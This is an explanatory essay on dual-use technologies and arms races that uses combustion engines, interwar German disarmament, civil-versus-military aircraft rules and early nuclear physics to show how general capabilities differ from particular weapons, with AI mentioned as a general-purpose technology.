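# Dual-use technologies and arms races: general capabilities and particular weapons in combustion engines, nuclear physics, rocketry and AI

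## What separates a general capability from a weapon

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Combustion engines, nuclear physics, rocketry and artificial intelligence (AI) are all dual-use, and all four have changed how states fight or prepare to fight. None of them is a weapon in itself, the way a torpedo is. Engineers have to make weapons out of them, which takes much more work for some than for others. That difference affects how rivals interpret one another's investments and whether a treaty has anything definite to limit.

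A tank is a particular weapon, while a truck engine is a general capability. A tank's designers build it around its main gun, then add gun stabilisation and crew protection. An American M1 Abrams costs about $9 million, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of why states manage to limit some military technologies and not others. A truck engine can haul gravel or shells, and a bigger version can move a tank, but nothing about the engine determines how it will be used. It is therefore unclear what a government is racing for when it puts money into engine factories.

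States want general technologies partly because they bring wealth, and with it military power. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) distinguishes two routes from a broad technology to military strength. On the direct route, the technology goes into military equipment. On the indirect route, it makes industry as a whole more productive, so the country can produce more of everything, including arms. The paper cites Michael Beckley's finding, across hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, that economic productivity and military effectiveness go together. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) reports that from 1830 to 1890 national product per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, while in Russia, which was slow to industrialise, it grew by only 7 percent. These are correlations over long periods and do not isolate any one technology, but they make it reasonable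 for a state to want engines even if it never intends to build a tank.

### Capabilities, components and weapons

A general capability is knowledge or technique that people can use for many purposes, as opposed to one finished device. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, the economists Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey further distinguish principles from technologies. Mechanical advantage, for example, is a principle, while knowing how to make a lever that exploits it is a technology. By the same reasoning, nuclear physics is a body of principles, and the reactor and the bomb are technologies that engineers derived from it.

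Some general capabilities are also what economists call general-purpose technologies. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, briefly defines such a technology as one with many uses that raises productivity throughout the economy. Ding and Dafoe set out three criteria on which most economists agree.

- The technology has great scope for continual improvement.
- It is pervasive, which means both a wide variety of uses and a wide range of users. A screw has only the second of these: nearly every industry uses screws, but always to fasten things together.
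- It has strong complementarities with other technologies, so that most of the benefit arrives only when those change too.

Factory electrification is the standard example of the last criterion. Owners who only replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained very little. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. As a result, electricity had its full effect on manufacturing productivity only in the 1920s, although the first industrial dynamo dates from the 1870s.

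Jeffrey Ding offers a quick test of generality in *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview on the podcast The New Bazaar. If one technology enables another, the enabling one is more general. AI is more general than electric vehicles by this test, because advances in AI will transform the electric vehicle industry, while advances in electric vehicles are not transforming AI.

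Scholars disagree about where the boundary lies, and Bekar and colleagues concede that being general-purpose is "a matter of degree". The economist Ruttan (2006) listed six general-purpose technologies: nuclear power, the space industries, aircraft, computers, semiconductors and the internet. Ding and Dafoe would exclude nuclear power. They say the military applications of fission amount to nuclear weapons, which omits naval reactors, though including them would hardly lengthen the list. Vaynman and Volpe count electricity and radioisotopes as the civilian uses, and note that no others have been added in seven decades. Rocketry is narrow in a different way, because all a rocket does is move a payload, which may be a satellite or a warhead.

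One could say something similar of the combustion engine, which turns fuel into motion. However, Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft engines because their uses lack variety. Bekar and colleagues prefer a looser definition, which includes a technology with a single generic function if most of the economy uses it and it leads to many further inventions. The combustion engine easily meets this definition, but rocketry so far does not. AI has a stronger claim under either definition because its uses already range from writing software to recognising images.

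Every general-purpose technology is dual-use, as Ding and Dafoe point out, but many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose. The label "dual-use" is so broad that it covers even the howitzer, because road crews in the American mountains fire old army howitzers at snowfields to bring down avalanches before they become dangerous.

Vaynman and Volpe define the military categories more strictly. A weapon is an object used to injure enemy people or damage enemy property. A weapon platform is a vehicle or delivery system that carries a weapon to its target, such as a tank, a bomber or a missile. An enabler, such as electricity or the combustion engine, makes weapons possible or better but cannot be a weapon or a platform by itself. Information technology is also an enabler because it supports a huge range of military activity without being a weapon, but a program written to break into or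 disable an enemy's computers is a weapon. The distinction is therefore between a capability and a particular application of it, which can be a weapon even if it consists only of code.

### From knowledge to a deployed force

Several steps separate an idea from an army, and at each of them somebody has to add something costly.

Building a tank first requires knowing how to burn fuel inside a cylinder and turn the force into motion. Developing that knowledge takes scientists, engineers and time. Outsiders can see most of it, because researchers publish and companies take out patents, but they learn little from it about anyone's intentions. Knowledge of electricity also spread openly. Ding and Dafoe report that twelve journals on electricity started between 1872 and 1882, in cities from Chicago to St Petersburg, and that engineers discussed military applications in the trade press alongside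 other uses.

Turning the knowledge into a component, such as a working engine, takes alloys, machine tools, skilled labour and capital. Outsiders can inspect the factory that makes the component, but they may still struggle to tell whether it serves a military purpose. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted arms manufacture in Germany, and the Allies told the inspectors enforcing it to separate general machinery from machinery meant for war material. Vaynman and Volpe, drawing on the historian Richard Shuster, describe how hard this was. Germany had some 7,000 factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods, and the firm Rheinmetall produced artillery under cover of railway work. The inspectors had to keep returning unannounced, and they could do so only because Germany had lost the war.

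The platform comes next. For a tank, this means armour, tracks and a hull that no haulage company would buy. Military and civilian designs differ so much here that an observer can hardly confuse them. Even an armoured cash van is an ordinary van or truck with plating and thick glass, and costs $50,000 to $500,000. But some platforms are the same for both uses, such as a pickup truck that can carry either soldiers or vegetables.

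The next step is adding the weapon itself. A tank's gun is part of the design from the beginning, but a pickup can be armed by mounting a heavy machine gun on the cargo bed, and the crew can later remove or hide it. British forces mounted machine guns on Ford Model Ts for desert attacks in the First World War. Today the American contractor Battelle turns a Toyota into a high-end fighting vehicle for roughly $300,000, while the US Army's purpose-built M2 Bradley costs around $5 million. The effort is distributed differently for nuclear weapons, where the hard part is making the fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core, and a civilian energy programme may do much of that openly. The CIA judged in 1957 that a country with fairly large reactors and processing plants needed relatively little further investment to start a weapons programme.

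A weapon becomes part of a fighting force once it has trained crews, ammunition, spare parts and doctrine, meaning an agreed way of using it with other weapons and troops. Tanks, for example, advance with infantry and artillery and need fuel trucks behind them. This last step is usually the easiest to observe, because it involves bases, exercises and supply lines. Even the howitzer is easy to classify at this step. The avalanche guns stand at fixed positions behind protective barriers, with a small stock of shells and a written record of each firing, whereas an army's batteries move about and carry large quantities of ammunition.

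States can also fail at this step after succeeding at the earlier ones. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat against Japan in 1904, but according to Ding and Dafoe, it could not take full advantage of military electrification because it lacked an electrical industry like Britain's. They conclude that buying one dynamo should not count as adopting electricity, and the same caution applies to counting prototypes.

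### Four questions to ask of a technology

Combustion engines, nuclear physics, rocketry and AI sit at different points between general capability and weapon. They differ in how many weapons they lead to, how long they take to convert into weapons, whether outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely they are used.

The more weapons a technology leads to, the harder it is to foresee its military consequences. By the First World War, militaries were using electricity for searchlights, field telegraphs, the central control of naval guns and the jamming of enemy signals, and nobody in the 1870s could have predicted all of these uses. Fission led to one overwhelming weapon. Ding and Dafoe stress that its effects on strategy were still hard to predict, but negotiators could at least name the weapon they were discussing.

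Conversion time is how long it takes to turn a civilian capability into a usable weapon. It matters because it affects how much warning a rival gets. Arming a pickup truck takes few modifications. Supplying a field army's artillery from guns used for avalanche control would be slow and achieve little, because the guns are few, old and scattered across remote mountains.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by how each version looks, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. Conversion speed is arguably a separate property, as the pickup shows. Anyone can see what the vehicle is for once the machine gun is mounted, but that may be too late for the information to be useful.

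Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It affects how much a country must reveal to inspectors. If a technology is confined to a few special plants, a government can admit foreign inspectors to those plants alone. But when a technology is used throughout industry and the armed forces, a proper inspection would expose most of what the country has, including military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe scored twenty-four armament technologies on distinguishability and integration, and their theory of arms control depends on how the two combine.

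### Arms races and technology races

In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in reaction to each other. The British and German naval programmes before 1914 are a classic case. Scharre uses a stricter definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, in which military spending in two or more countries grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace also required the countries to have roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled foreign policies. He put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25 percent. Other scholars use different thresholds or none at all.

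A technology race is competition to develop or adopt a general capability, whether or not weapons are the aim. Wallace's test would largely miss such a race, because a country could double its engine industry without changing its defence budget and would still become better able to build tanks quickly.

It is also harder to tell who is ahead in AI than in battleships, which analysts can count. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists research spending, manufacturing capacity, business adoption and deployed military systems as possible measures, and warns that a selective choice among them can support almost any story. Ding, interviewed by The Wire China, thinks that most governments look at the wrong stage of technological change, which he divides into invention, innovation (the first practical application) and diffusion through the economy. Being first to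 innovate may be decisive for a new drug, but he expects diffusion to matter most for a general-purpose technology, and diffusion has no finish line. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) makes this one of its main objections to the way American officials talk. The White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", promises economic and military benefits together, as if one contest would deliver both.

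The two kinds of race also differ in whether the competitors have anything to gain by stopping. Two states that both build battleships may end up poorer and no safer, but both could benefit from a race to build engines. Vaynman and Volpe note that states have never seriously considered an agreement to limit combustion engines or railways. They attribute this to the small benefit of mutual restraint rather than to the difficulty of telling civilian from military use.

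Competition in a general capability can still frighten a rival. International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for situations in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Scharre, following Charles Glaser, notes that making a rival less secure is not necessarily bad for a state and may even deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can leave both sides worse off. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly out of fear of French work on it, and soldiers on both sides suffered from gas without either army gaining much.

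General capabilities make the dilemma harder to escape because it is difficult to prove that a motive is defensive or purely commercial. Arbel and Tokson argue that each round of national investment in AI looks to the other side like evidence of hostile intent, and so prompts the next. An engine factory can raise the same suspicion on a smaller scale, because a neighbouring state can see the factory but has to guess what its orders are for. Researchers use formal models of rivalry to study how a state should respond to this uncertainty.

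## Combustion engines, from the motor car to the tank and the bomber, 1885 to 1939

Governments first had to deal with this uncertainty on a large scale after the First World War, when the victors tried to disarm Germany without closing down its industry. By then combustion engines drove tractors, lorries, aeroplanes and tanks, mainly because engineers had made them so light.

### Why a light engine opened so many uses

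An internal combustion engine burns fuel inside the cylinder, where the hot gas pushes directly on a piston, so it doesn't need a steam engine's boiler or the water to fill it. Karl Benz built his first motor car in Mannheim in 1885. Its engine weighed about 100 kilograms and produced about three-quarters of a horsepower, just enough to drive a three-wheeled carriage along a good road.

Over the next thirty years engineers got far more power out of each kilogram. An engine has to move its own weight before it can move anything else, and this matters most in an aeroplane. The power an aeroplane needs to stay in level flight is roughly

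P = W × v / (η × L/D)

where W is its weight, v its speed, L/D its ratio of lift to drag, and η the share of the engine's power that the propeller turns into useful thrust. A heavier engine raises W, so the aeroplane needs more power, which usually means a heavier engine again.

The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with a 12-horsepower engine that weighed about 80 kilograms. The whole aircraft, with its pilot, weighed about 340 kilograms. If their engine had weighed as much per horsepower as Benz's engine of 1885, it would have weighed 1.6 tonnes. The American Liberty aero engine of 1917 produced 400 horsepower and weighed about 380 kilograms, less than a kilogram per horsepower.

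The Liberty also shows how hard it is to tell an engine's purpose from its design. Engineers from the car industry designed it for military aircraft, and car companies, including Packard and Ford, built it. After the war, smugglers put surplus Liberties into fast boats to bring alcohol into the United States during Prohibition. The Soviet Union used the engine and a copy of it in tanks in the early 1930s, and the British firm Nuffield built a version for tanks at the end of the decade.

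### The tractor and the tank

The tank's tracks came from farming. In 1904 the Californian manufacturer Benjamin Holt replaced the wheels of a steam tractor with tracks because wheeled machines sank into the soft soil of the San Joaquin delta. Within a few years he was selling tracked tractors with petrol engines, which the British and French armies bought to pull heavy guns. In October 1914 Ernest Swinton, a British officer who had heard of the Holt tractor, proposed an armed and armoured machine that could cross trenches on similar tracks.

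The British tank's engine was much easier to provide than its tracks. The 105-horsepower Daimler engine already powered a heavy tractor made by William Foster & Co., an agricultural engineering firm in Lincoln. Foster's first prototype, in September 1915, ran on lengthened American tractor tracks, which came off when it crossed a trench, so the firm had to design new ones. The tank also needed armour plate, a hull long enough to span a trench, and guns mounted in the sides. The finished Mark I weighed 28 tons and had a top speed of less than 4 miles an hour. Four of its eight crew members drove and steered it.

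Britain first sent tanks into battle at Flers-Courcelette on 15 September 1916, 23 months after Swinton's proposal. The army had assigned 49 to the attack, and about a third of them broke down or got stuck before it began. At Cambrai in November 1917 the British attacked with more than 400 tanks, on firm ground and with artillery that had not warned the Germans by firing for days beforehand. They advanced about five miles, but a German counter-attack soon retook much of that territory. The tanks at Cambrai had better armour than the Mark I but the same basic engine, so most of the improvement came from numbers, firm ground and tactics.

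Germany had invented the motor car, yet it built only about 20 tanks of its own during the First World War. France built about 3,000 of a single light model, the Renault FT, which a car manufacturer designed. German engineers could make good engines, but their army started work on tanks later and gave its scarce steel and factory capacity to other weapons. The number of engine factories in each country in 1914 would therefore have been a poor guide to which countries would have tanks in 1918.

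### The aeroplane and the bomber

Armies used aeroplanes in war sooner than tractors, because a pilot could lean out and drop something. On 1 November 1911, less than eight years after the Wrights' first flight, the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti dropped four small bombs by hand from an ordinary monoplane onto Ottoman positions in Libya. The bombs did very little damage.

Besides an engine and a pilot, a useful bomber needed to be able to lift a heavy load, aim it and release it cleanly, find its way over enemy country, and defend itself against fighters. The Russian Ilya Muromets shows how early airliners and bombers overlapped. Igor Sikorsky designed it in 1913 as a passenger aircraft with a heated saloon, and by early 1915 the Russian army was using it as a four-engined bomber. Germany's Gotha bombers had two 260-horsepower engines and a crew of three, and could carry a few hundred kilograms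 of bombs to England. Their raid on London on 13 June 1917 killed 162 people.

After the armistice, airlines bought surplus bombers, such as the Handley Page O/400, fitted them with seats and began flying passengers between London and Paris in 1919. Anyone who had seen these conversions could easily imagine turning airliners into bombers.

### The lorry and army supply

An army can use a lorry without converting it. Germany began paying civilians in 1908 to buy lorries that met military requirements, on condition that the army could take them in wartime, and Britain later set up a similar scheme. Both governments thus had a reserve of lorries that carried goods such as beer and furniture in peacetime.

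The lorry's military value became clear at Verdun in 1916, where German guns threatened the main railway and the French army had to rely on one road from Bar-le-Duc and a small local line. At the peak, lorries passed at an average of one every 14 seconds and carried some 90,000 men and 50,000 tonnes of supplies a week. The French organised the route to keep traffic moving. They closed the road to horse traffic, stationed repair crews along it, and had labourers shovel stone under the wheels all day. None of this required changes to the lorries, so inspecting them would not have revealed it.

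The Allies met this difficulty in Germany. In February 1922 a member of the British Parliament asked about reports that the German government was leasing army motor transport services to commercial companies in name only, so that it could take them back at any time (Hansard, 1922). Such a lease would have been an inexpensive evasion, because the lorries would have kept doing commercial work until the army wanted them.

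### Disarming an industrial country

The Treaty of Versailles came into force in January 1920. The US State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)* prints the treaty's arms clauses with notes on how the Allies applied them. Under these clauses, Germany could make arms only in factories that the Allies approved, and had to close every other arms factory within three months. It could not make or import tanks or armoured cars. It also had to surrender any "special plant intended for the manufacture of military material" that its small permitted army did not need.

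*From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) describes an inspection system in which about 400 Allied officers, with some 1,000 supporting staff, could go anywhere in Germany at any time, and Germany had no right to refuse them. The military commission alone carried out 33,381 inspections before it left in 1927. It stationed eight officers permanently in Essen, home of the arms firm Krupp, over German protests that the treaty allowed visits but not residence. It also paid informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of whatever they helped to find. At one plant in Saxony, inspectors discovered 600 hidden barrels for 105-millimetre guns.

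The treaty did not define war material, so beyond obvious items such as gun barrels, the officers had to decide case by case. Brigadier-General J. H. Morgan, a British member of the commission, asked whether a field kitchen or a motor lorry counted, and whether a forged ingot of gun steel was war material before anyone had bored it. Nitrogen compounds could become fertiliser or explosives, and practically the same machines made sporting and military rifles. The treaty banned submarines but did not mention conning towers. Naval inspectors still objected when a German firm built submarine conning towers, which the firm said were for a Dutch customer.

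The machinery caused even more trouble than the products. Vaynman and Volpe's figure of about 7,000 factories, cited earlier, needs qualifying because Morgan used the same number for munition factories alone, in an account retold in *Disarming Germany* (1925) in New Zealand's Patea & Waverley Press. That is still a great many for 400 officers, and most of the factories had started making ordinary goods. At one arsenal, presses that had stamped cartridges were making kitchen utensils, and machines that had punched holes in cartridge cases were punching them in trouser buttons. Workers at Spandau, near Berlin, used fuse-making machinery to produce bath taps.

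Morgan suspected that some of this was a pretence to save the machines, and some of it surely was. But the converted machines really were making civilian goods such as bath taps, and Morgan conceded that the commission could not scrap them all "without destroying German industry". The Allies also had a financial reason to hold back. Vaynman and Volpe report that the Germans argued they needed their means of production to pay reparations, the compensation the Allies were demanding for the war.

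So the inspectors destroyed the specialised equipment and supervised the conversion of the rest. At Krupp they smashed presses, gauges and whole workshops. Clement Attlee, then a junior war minister, told Parliament in 1924 that inspectors had been living in the works for four years and that nearly all the special apparatus for making war material had gone (Hansard, 1924). Across Germany, though, few machines were given up. The US State Department's notes reproduce totals that Hitler announced on 16 March 1935, when he was reintroducing conscription and wanted to show how thoroughly Germany had disarmed. They include 130,558 machine guns, 59 tanks and only 2,500 machines from the former war industry.

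Even the factories allowed to make arms had largely turned to other work. In June 1926 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, said that Germany had 33 authorised arms factories and that they were "chiefly engaged in commercial production" (Hansard, 1926). A count of arms factories would therefore have included a good deal of civilian industry, and much potential arms production lay in factories that would have been counted as civilian.

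After a general inspection of more than 2,000 sites in the mid-1920s, the Allies found that Germany had complied with 95 percent of the disarmament terms, though they still complained, among other things, that its industry had not been fully converted. Tanner notes that German forces still lacked heavy weapons and doubts that violations in the 1920s added much to Germany's strength in the late 1930s, but gives more weight to the work that kept German designers up to date. Because the treaty did not control military spending, Germany could continue research at home and work with forbidden weapons abroad. German crews trained with tanks at Kazan and with aircraft at Lipetsk, both in the Soviet Union. The army gave its secret tank prototypes the cover name "tractor".

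### Separating civil aircraft from military ones

The Allies were already worried about German aviation in 1919. Minutes of their discussions that year, which the US State Department published, include a report that "the best military brains of Germany" were working on aeroplanes. The treaty permanently banned a German air force. For six months it also banned Germany from making or importing any aircraft, aircraft engines or parts for either, as the US State Department's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)* shows. The Allies kept the ban on aircraft production in place until May 1922 because they were not satisfied that Germany had handed over its military equipment.

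When production resumed, Germany could build only civil aircraft, which the Allies defined with nine rules. According to *German Aircraft*, a newspaper report of March 1922, an aircraft that exceeded certain limits of weight, size, speed and engine power counted as military and had to be destroyed. The limits were tight, and included a top speed of 170 kilometres an hour, a ceiling of 4,000 metres and a useful load of 600 kilograms. A single-seater with more than 60 horsepower counted as military regardless of its use.

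These rules gave inspectors something to measure, which inspectors in the factories lacked. But the rules were based on performance, which airlines want as well as air forces. The engineer Adolf Rohrbach had built a four-engined metal monoplane at Staaken, near Berlin, that could carry up to 18 passengers at more than 200 kilometres an hour. It was years ahead of other airliners when it flew in 1920. The Allied inspectors had it broken up in 1922. Rohrbach moved production to Denmark, Claudius Dornier built flying boats in Italy, and Hugo Junkers opened factories in Sweden and the Soviet Union, all beyond the inspectors' reach.

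Fixed limits also go out of date. If the Allies had kept the 1922 speed limit, any modern airliner would have broken it by the mid-1930s, so they would have had to keep raising it or treat every new passenger aircraft as a bomber. They revised the rules in 1925, then gave them up in an agreement with Germany on 22 May 1926, as part of a wider reconciliation that brought Germany into the League of Nations that September.

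The 1926 agreement instead limited the number of military and police pilots. Over six years, no more than 36 members of the German army and navy and 50 police officers could hold pilots' licences. Germany also had to keep lists of its aircraft factories, engines, pilots and flying clubs for the League. But a state airline and civilian flying schools could train as many pilots as they liked. The new airline Lufthansa grew quickly, and its director Erhard Milch helped to build the air force whose existence Germany announced in March 1935.

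### Whether "war potential" counted as armament

The same question came up at the League of Nations about whole economies. In 1926 a Preparatory Commission began work on a general disarmament treaty and had to decide what "armaments" meant. French delegates wanted to take account of a country's war potential, meaning the population, factories, raw materials and transport it could turn to war. Germany had more than 60 million people to France's roughly 40 million, and a larger chemical and steel industry. France expected that if a treaty gave both countries equal armies, Germany would overtake it within months of a war starting.

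The argument had some support in the League's founding Covenant (1919). In Article 8, members promised to exchange information about industries "adaptable to war-like purposes", though not to limit them. British and American delegates wanted a treaty to cover forces that existed in peacetime and that others could count. They asked how anyone would compare a steel mill with a battalion, and the United States, which had the largest industry in the world, did not want that industry counted as a weapon.

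France was right that output and manpower had decided much of the last war. But including potential would have penalised countries for being productive and left them little to negotiate about, because no government was going to close car factories to balance a neighbour's lower birth rate.

The commission's draft treaty of December 1930 left out war potential. It came close to limiting engines by proposing ceilings on the number and total horsepower of each country's military aeroplanes. The horsepower ceiling applied only to aircraft in the armed forces, so an identical engine in an airliner did not count. The draft also asked governments not to require military features in civil aircraft. According to the US State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)*, the commission had spent several years on the difference between civil and military aviation, starting from the rules once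 imposed on Germany.

### The plan to put airlines under international control

By the time the Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, many people expected the next war to begin with a devastating air attack on cities. Stanley Baldwin, a leading member of the British government, told Parliament that November that "the bomber will always get through". Abolishing bombers, the obvious answer, would have left everyone exposed to whichever country had the most airliners, since airliners could also drop bombs. *World police for world peace* (2009), a history of British ideas about air power, describes international control of aviation as a third way between disarmament and matching rival air forces, and says it had support "from surprising quarters".

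France put forward the most detailed plan, in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). The plan started from the claim that arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. Air forces therefore had to keep growing to stay ahead of their neighbours' airlines, even if those airlines had no warlike purpose. The French wanted to remove the commercial cause of this security dilemma without holding back air travel.

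Under the plan, only new international bodies called Air Transport Unions could own transport aircraft above a certain size. They would plan routes, choose models and share out orders among the member states' factories. International companies would run the services with pilots from many countries. The League could requisition the aircraft to act against an aggressor, and governments would promise never to seize them. National owners could keep small aircraft. The French left the size limit blank and admitted in a footnote that engine power might have to be limited as well as weight.

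That footnote points to the weakest part of the scheme, which needed the same dividing line that had caused such trouble in Germany. Politics was an even bigger problem. In February 1933 the British delegate Anthony Eden argued that nobody could abolish military aircraft without international control of civil ones. According to *Regulation of Aviation*, a newspaper report from the time, the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, replied that his country's geographical position made such control neither feasible nor desirable. In April, Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States jointly declared that they could not accept such control outside Europe, according to Hansard (1934). These were large countries with long distances to cover, and they saw no reason to give up their airlines to calm French and British fears.

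Europe might have gone ahead alone, but its scheme would have left out American and Japanese aircraft, and Britain had reservations. The British draft treaty would have banned bombing except "for police purposes" in outlying regions, meaning against rebels in the empire. *War from Air*, a newspaper report of May 1933, says that this exception provoked an outcry and that delegates asked sarcastically why only remote peoples should enjoy this benefit of civilisation. Germany would have had to put its civil aviation, officially the only kind it had, under foreign control while its neighbours still had bombers. It had little reason to agree unless the others disarmed first, which France would not do.

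Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the talks lapsed the next year. In June 1935 Eden told Parliament that pressing to resume them would serve no useful purpose until governments reached a wider understanding (Hansard, 1935). By then Germany had an air force, so the original problem of a country with airliners but no bombers no longer existed.

The difficulty of classifying aircraft contributed to the failure but was probably not decisive. Delegates could have picked an arbitrary weight limit and revised it every few years, but they could not find a sequence of steps that kept every country feeling safe throughout.

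### What happened to the airliners

The fear behind the French plan was reasonable in the early 1930s, when an airliner could look like a better bomber, on speed alone, than a new military one. The Handley Page Heyford, a British heavy bomber that entered service in 1933, was a biplane with a top speed of 142 miles an hour. The American Douglas DC-2 airliner, which entered service in 1934, could do about 210. That October, a DC-2 carrying passengers and mail came second in an air race from England to Australia, behind a purpose-built racing aircraft.

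Germany carried out, on a large scale, the conversion that the French had feared. The Junkers Ju 52, a three-engined airliner of 1932, became the new air force's stopgap bomber, and Junkers delivered about 450 in 1934 and 1935. The conversion added bomb bays in the fuselage, a machine gun on top and another in a retractable tub below. The aircraft could carry about 1,500 kilograms of bombs at up to 275 kilometres an hour. In the Spanish Civil War it did well against weak opposition, but after Soviet fighters arrived in late 1936 the Germans moved it mostly to night raids. In 1937 the Heinkel He 111 began to replace it, with a similar load and a top speed nearly 100 kilometres an hour higher. The Ju 52 had always been a good transport, and it spent most of the next war in that role.

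Heinkel designed the He 111 as a bomber, but it first appeared in public as an airliner, in January 1936. The passenger version had a cramped smoking compartment where the bombs would go. The disguise worked for a while only because few people asked why an airline would want an aircraft that carried just ten people and was expensive to run.

In the United States, Douglas saved money and time by using the wings and other parts of its airliners in the B-18, but the result was a weaker bomber. In 1935 the B-18 competed against a four-engined Boeing that later became the B-17. The Boeing was faster and could carry more, but it cost almost twice as much and its prototype crashed during the trials. The army bought the B-18 in quantity, and within a few years regarded it as obsolete.

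Two other designs support the French case better. The Italian Savoia-Marchetti SM.79 began in 1934 as a fast transport for eight passengers. As a bomber it reached about 430 kilometres an hour and outran many of the fighters it met in Spain. In Britain, the newspaper owner Lord Rothermere paid for a private passenger aircraft, the Bristol 142, which flew in 1935 at just over 300 miles an hour, faster than any fighter the Royal Air Force then had. To turn it into the Blenheim bomber, Bristol had to move the wing higher up the fuselage to make room for a bomb bay. Squadrons received the first Blenheims in 1937, by which time new fighters were overtaking them in speed.

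Both aircraft began as unusually fast machines for a few passengers, and their makers redesigned them before they went to war. An ordinary airliner was less suited to bombing. Its wing structure often ran through the space near the centre of gravity where a bomb bay should go, and its owners wanted a roomy cabin and low fuel bills. It had no protection against gunfire and nowhere convenient to put gunners. These shortcomings mattered more as purpose-built bombers and fighters improved in the second half of the decade. A 1939 airliner such as the DC-3 was more than 100 miles an hour slower than the German fighters it would have met.

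The French were therefore right that a workshop could turn an airliner into a bomber, but mostly wrong about how long such bombers would be useful. Conversion made sense for a country that had no bombers and faced few fighters, as in Spain in 1936, but it offered little against a modern air force. Civil aviation contributed more through its designers, factories and trained pilots, and an international body that owned only the aircraft would have left most of these under national control.

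### Counting weapons and leaving engines alone

No government accepted a lasting limit on engines in this period. The Versailles ban on making aircraft engines was temporary, and the victors imposed it on a defeated Germany. The horsepower ceiling of 1930 never came into force. The bans and limits that worked for a time applied to finished machines. Inspectors could recognise and count tanks, as governments counted battleships under the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. Aircraft were harder to classify, since a bomber with racks and gunners was easy enough to identify, but whether a fast airliner counted as a bomber was open to argument.

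Engines also moved freely between countries that were becoming enemies. Time reported that Britain sold Germany 80 Armstrong Siddeley aircraft engines some time after Hitler came to power. When the French embassy pointed out that such powerful engines could easily go into bombers, it received a curt answer. British law required a special licence to export war supplies, but these were commercial engines. The first prototype of the Messerschmitt Bf 109, which became Germany's main fighter, flew in 1935 with a Rolls-Royce engine.

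## Nuclear physics, from fission to safeguards, 1938 to 2026

By the mid-1930s every industrial country could build a combustion engine from ordinary metals and run it on fuel anyone could buy. A nuclear weapon needs a material that no country had in useful quantities before the Second World War, and making it takes large, unusual plants. Governments could therefore try to control the material as well as the finished bomb, but civilian nuclear power would soon need some of the same plants.

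### From the laboratory to the bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium's. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split and that this must release a great deal of energy. They called the process fission. Early in 1939 physicists in Paris and New York showed that fission also releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. A chain reaction gives steady heat if it is controlled and can cause an explosion if it is not.

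At first, physicists published openly on fission. About a hundred papers appeared within a year or so, but nobody could have learned from them what any government was planning. In 1940 British and American physicists began to withhold their results. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed in 1942 that leading physicists were no longer appearing in the journals, and he warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

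Fissile material was harder to obtain than knowledge of the physics. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up only 0.7 percent. The two are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by a difference in weight of about 1 percent. Plutonium, the other fissile material, forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the used fuel.

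The American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than 60 percent of that went to the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and about 20 percent to the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for about 4 percent. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment.

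The first reactor to supply a public electricity grid opened at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1954, nine years after the first atomic bomb. Everyone who later negotiated over civilian nuclear energy therefore already knew it could lead to weapons. Combustion engines, by contrast, had powered cars and tractors for decades before anyone built a tank.

### A plan to put the dangerous plants under one owner

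In early 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, how to control atomic energy. The committee set up a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The board's physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The result was the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

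The consultants had first tried to design an inspection system to enforce a ban on atomic weapons. They gave up because of much the same problem that had troubled the Allied inspectors in Germany. Peaceful work and bomb work were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", so a country could go most of the way to a bomb without breaking any promise.

The board estimated that guarding a single enrichment plant of the kind at Oak Ridge would take 300 inspectors, when the Allies had used about 400 officers to check all of German industry. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, including where scientists worked and probably what students were doing. The board thought nobody with the necessary talent would want such a job, and that inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind the people they were watching. It wrote that "one cannot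 look intelligently for a factory" of an unknown kind. It also expected suspicion to reinforce itself, because a government that feared its neighbour was cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first.

They were hopeful because nobody could make fissile material on a useful scale without starting from uranium. They conceded that the problem would have been vastly harder if clay or iron could have been used instead.

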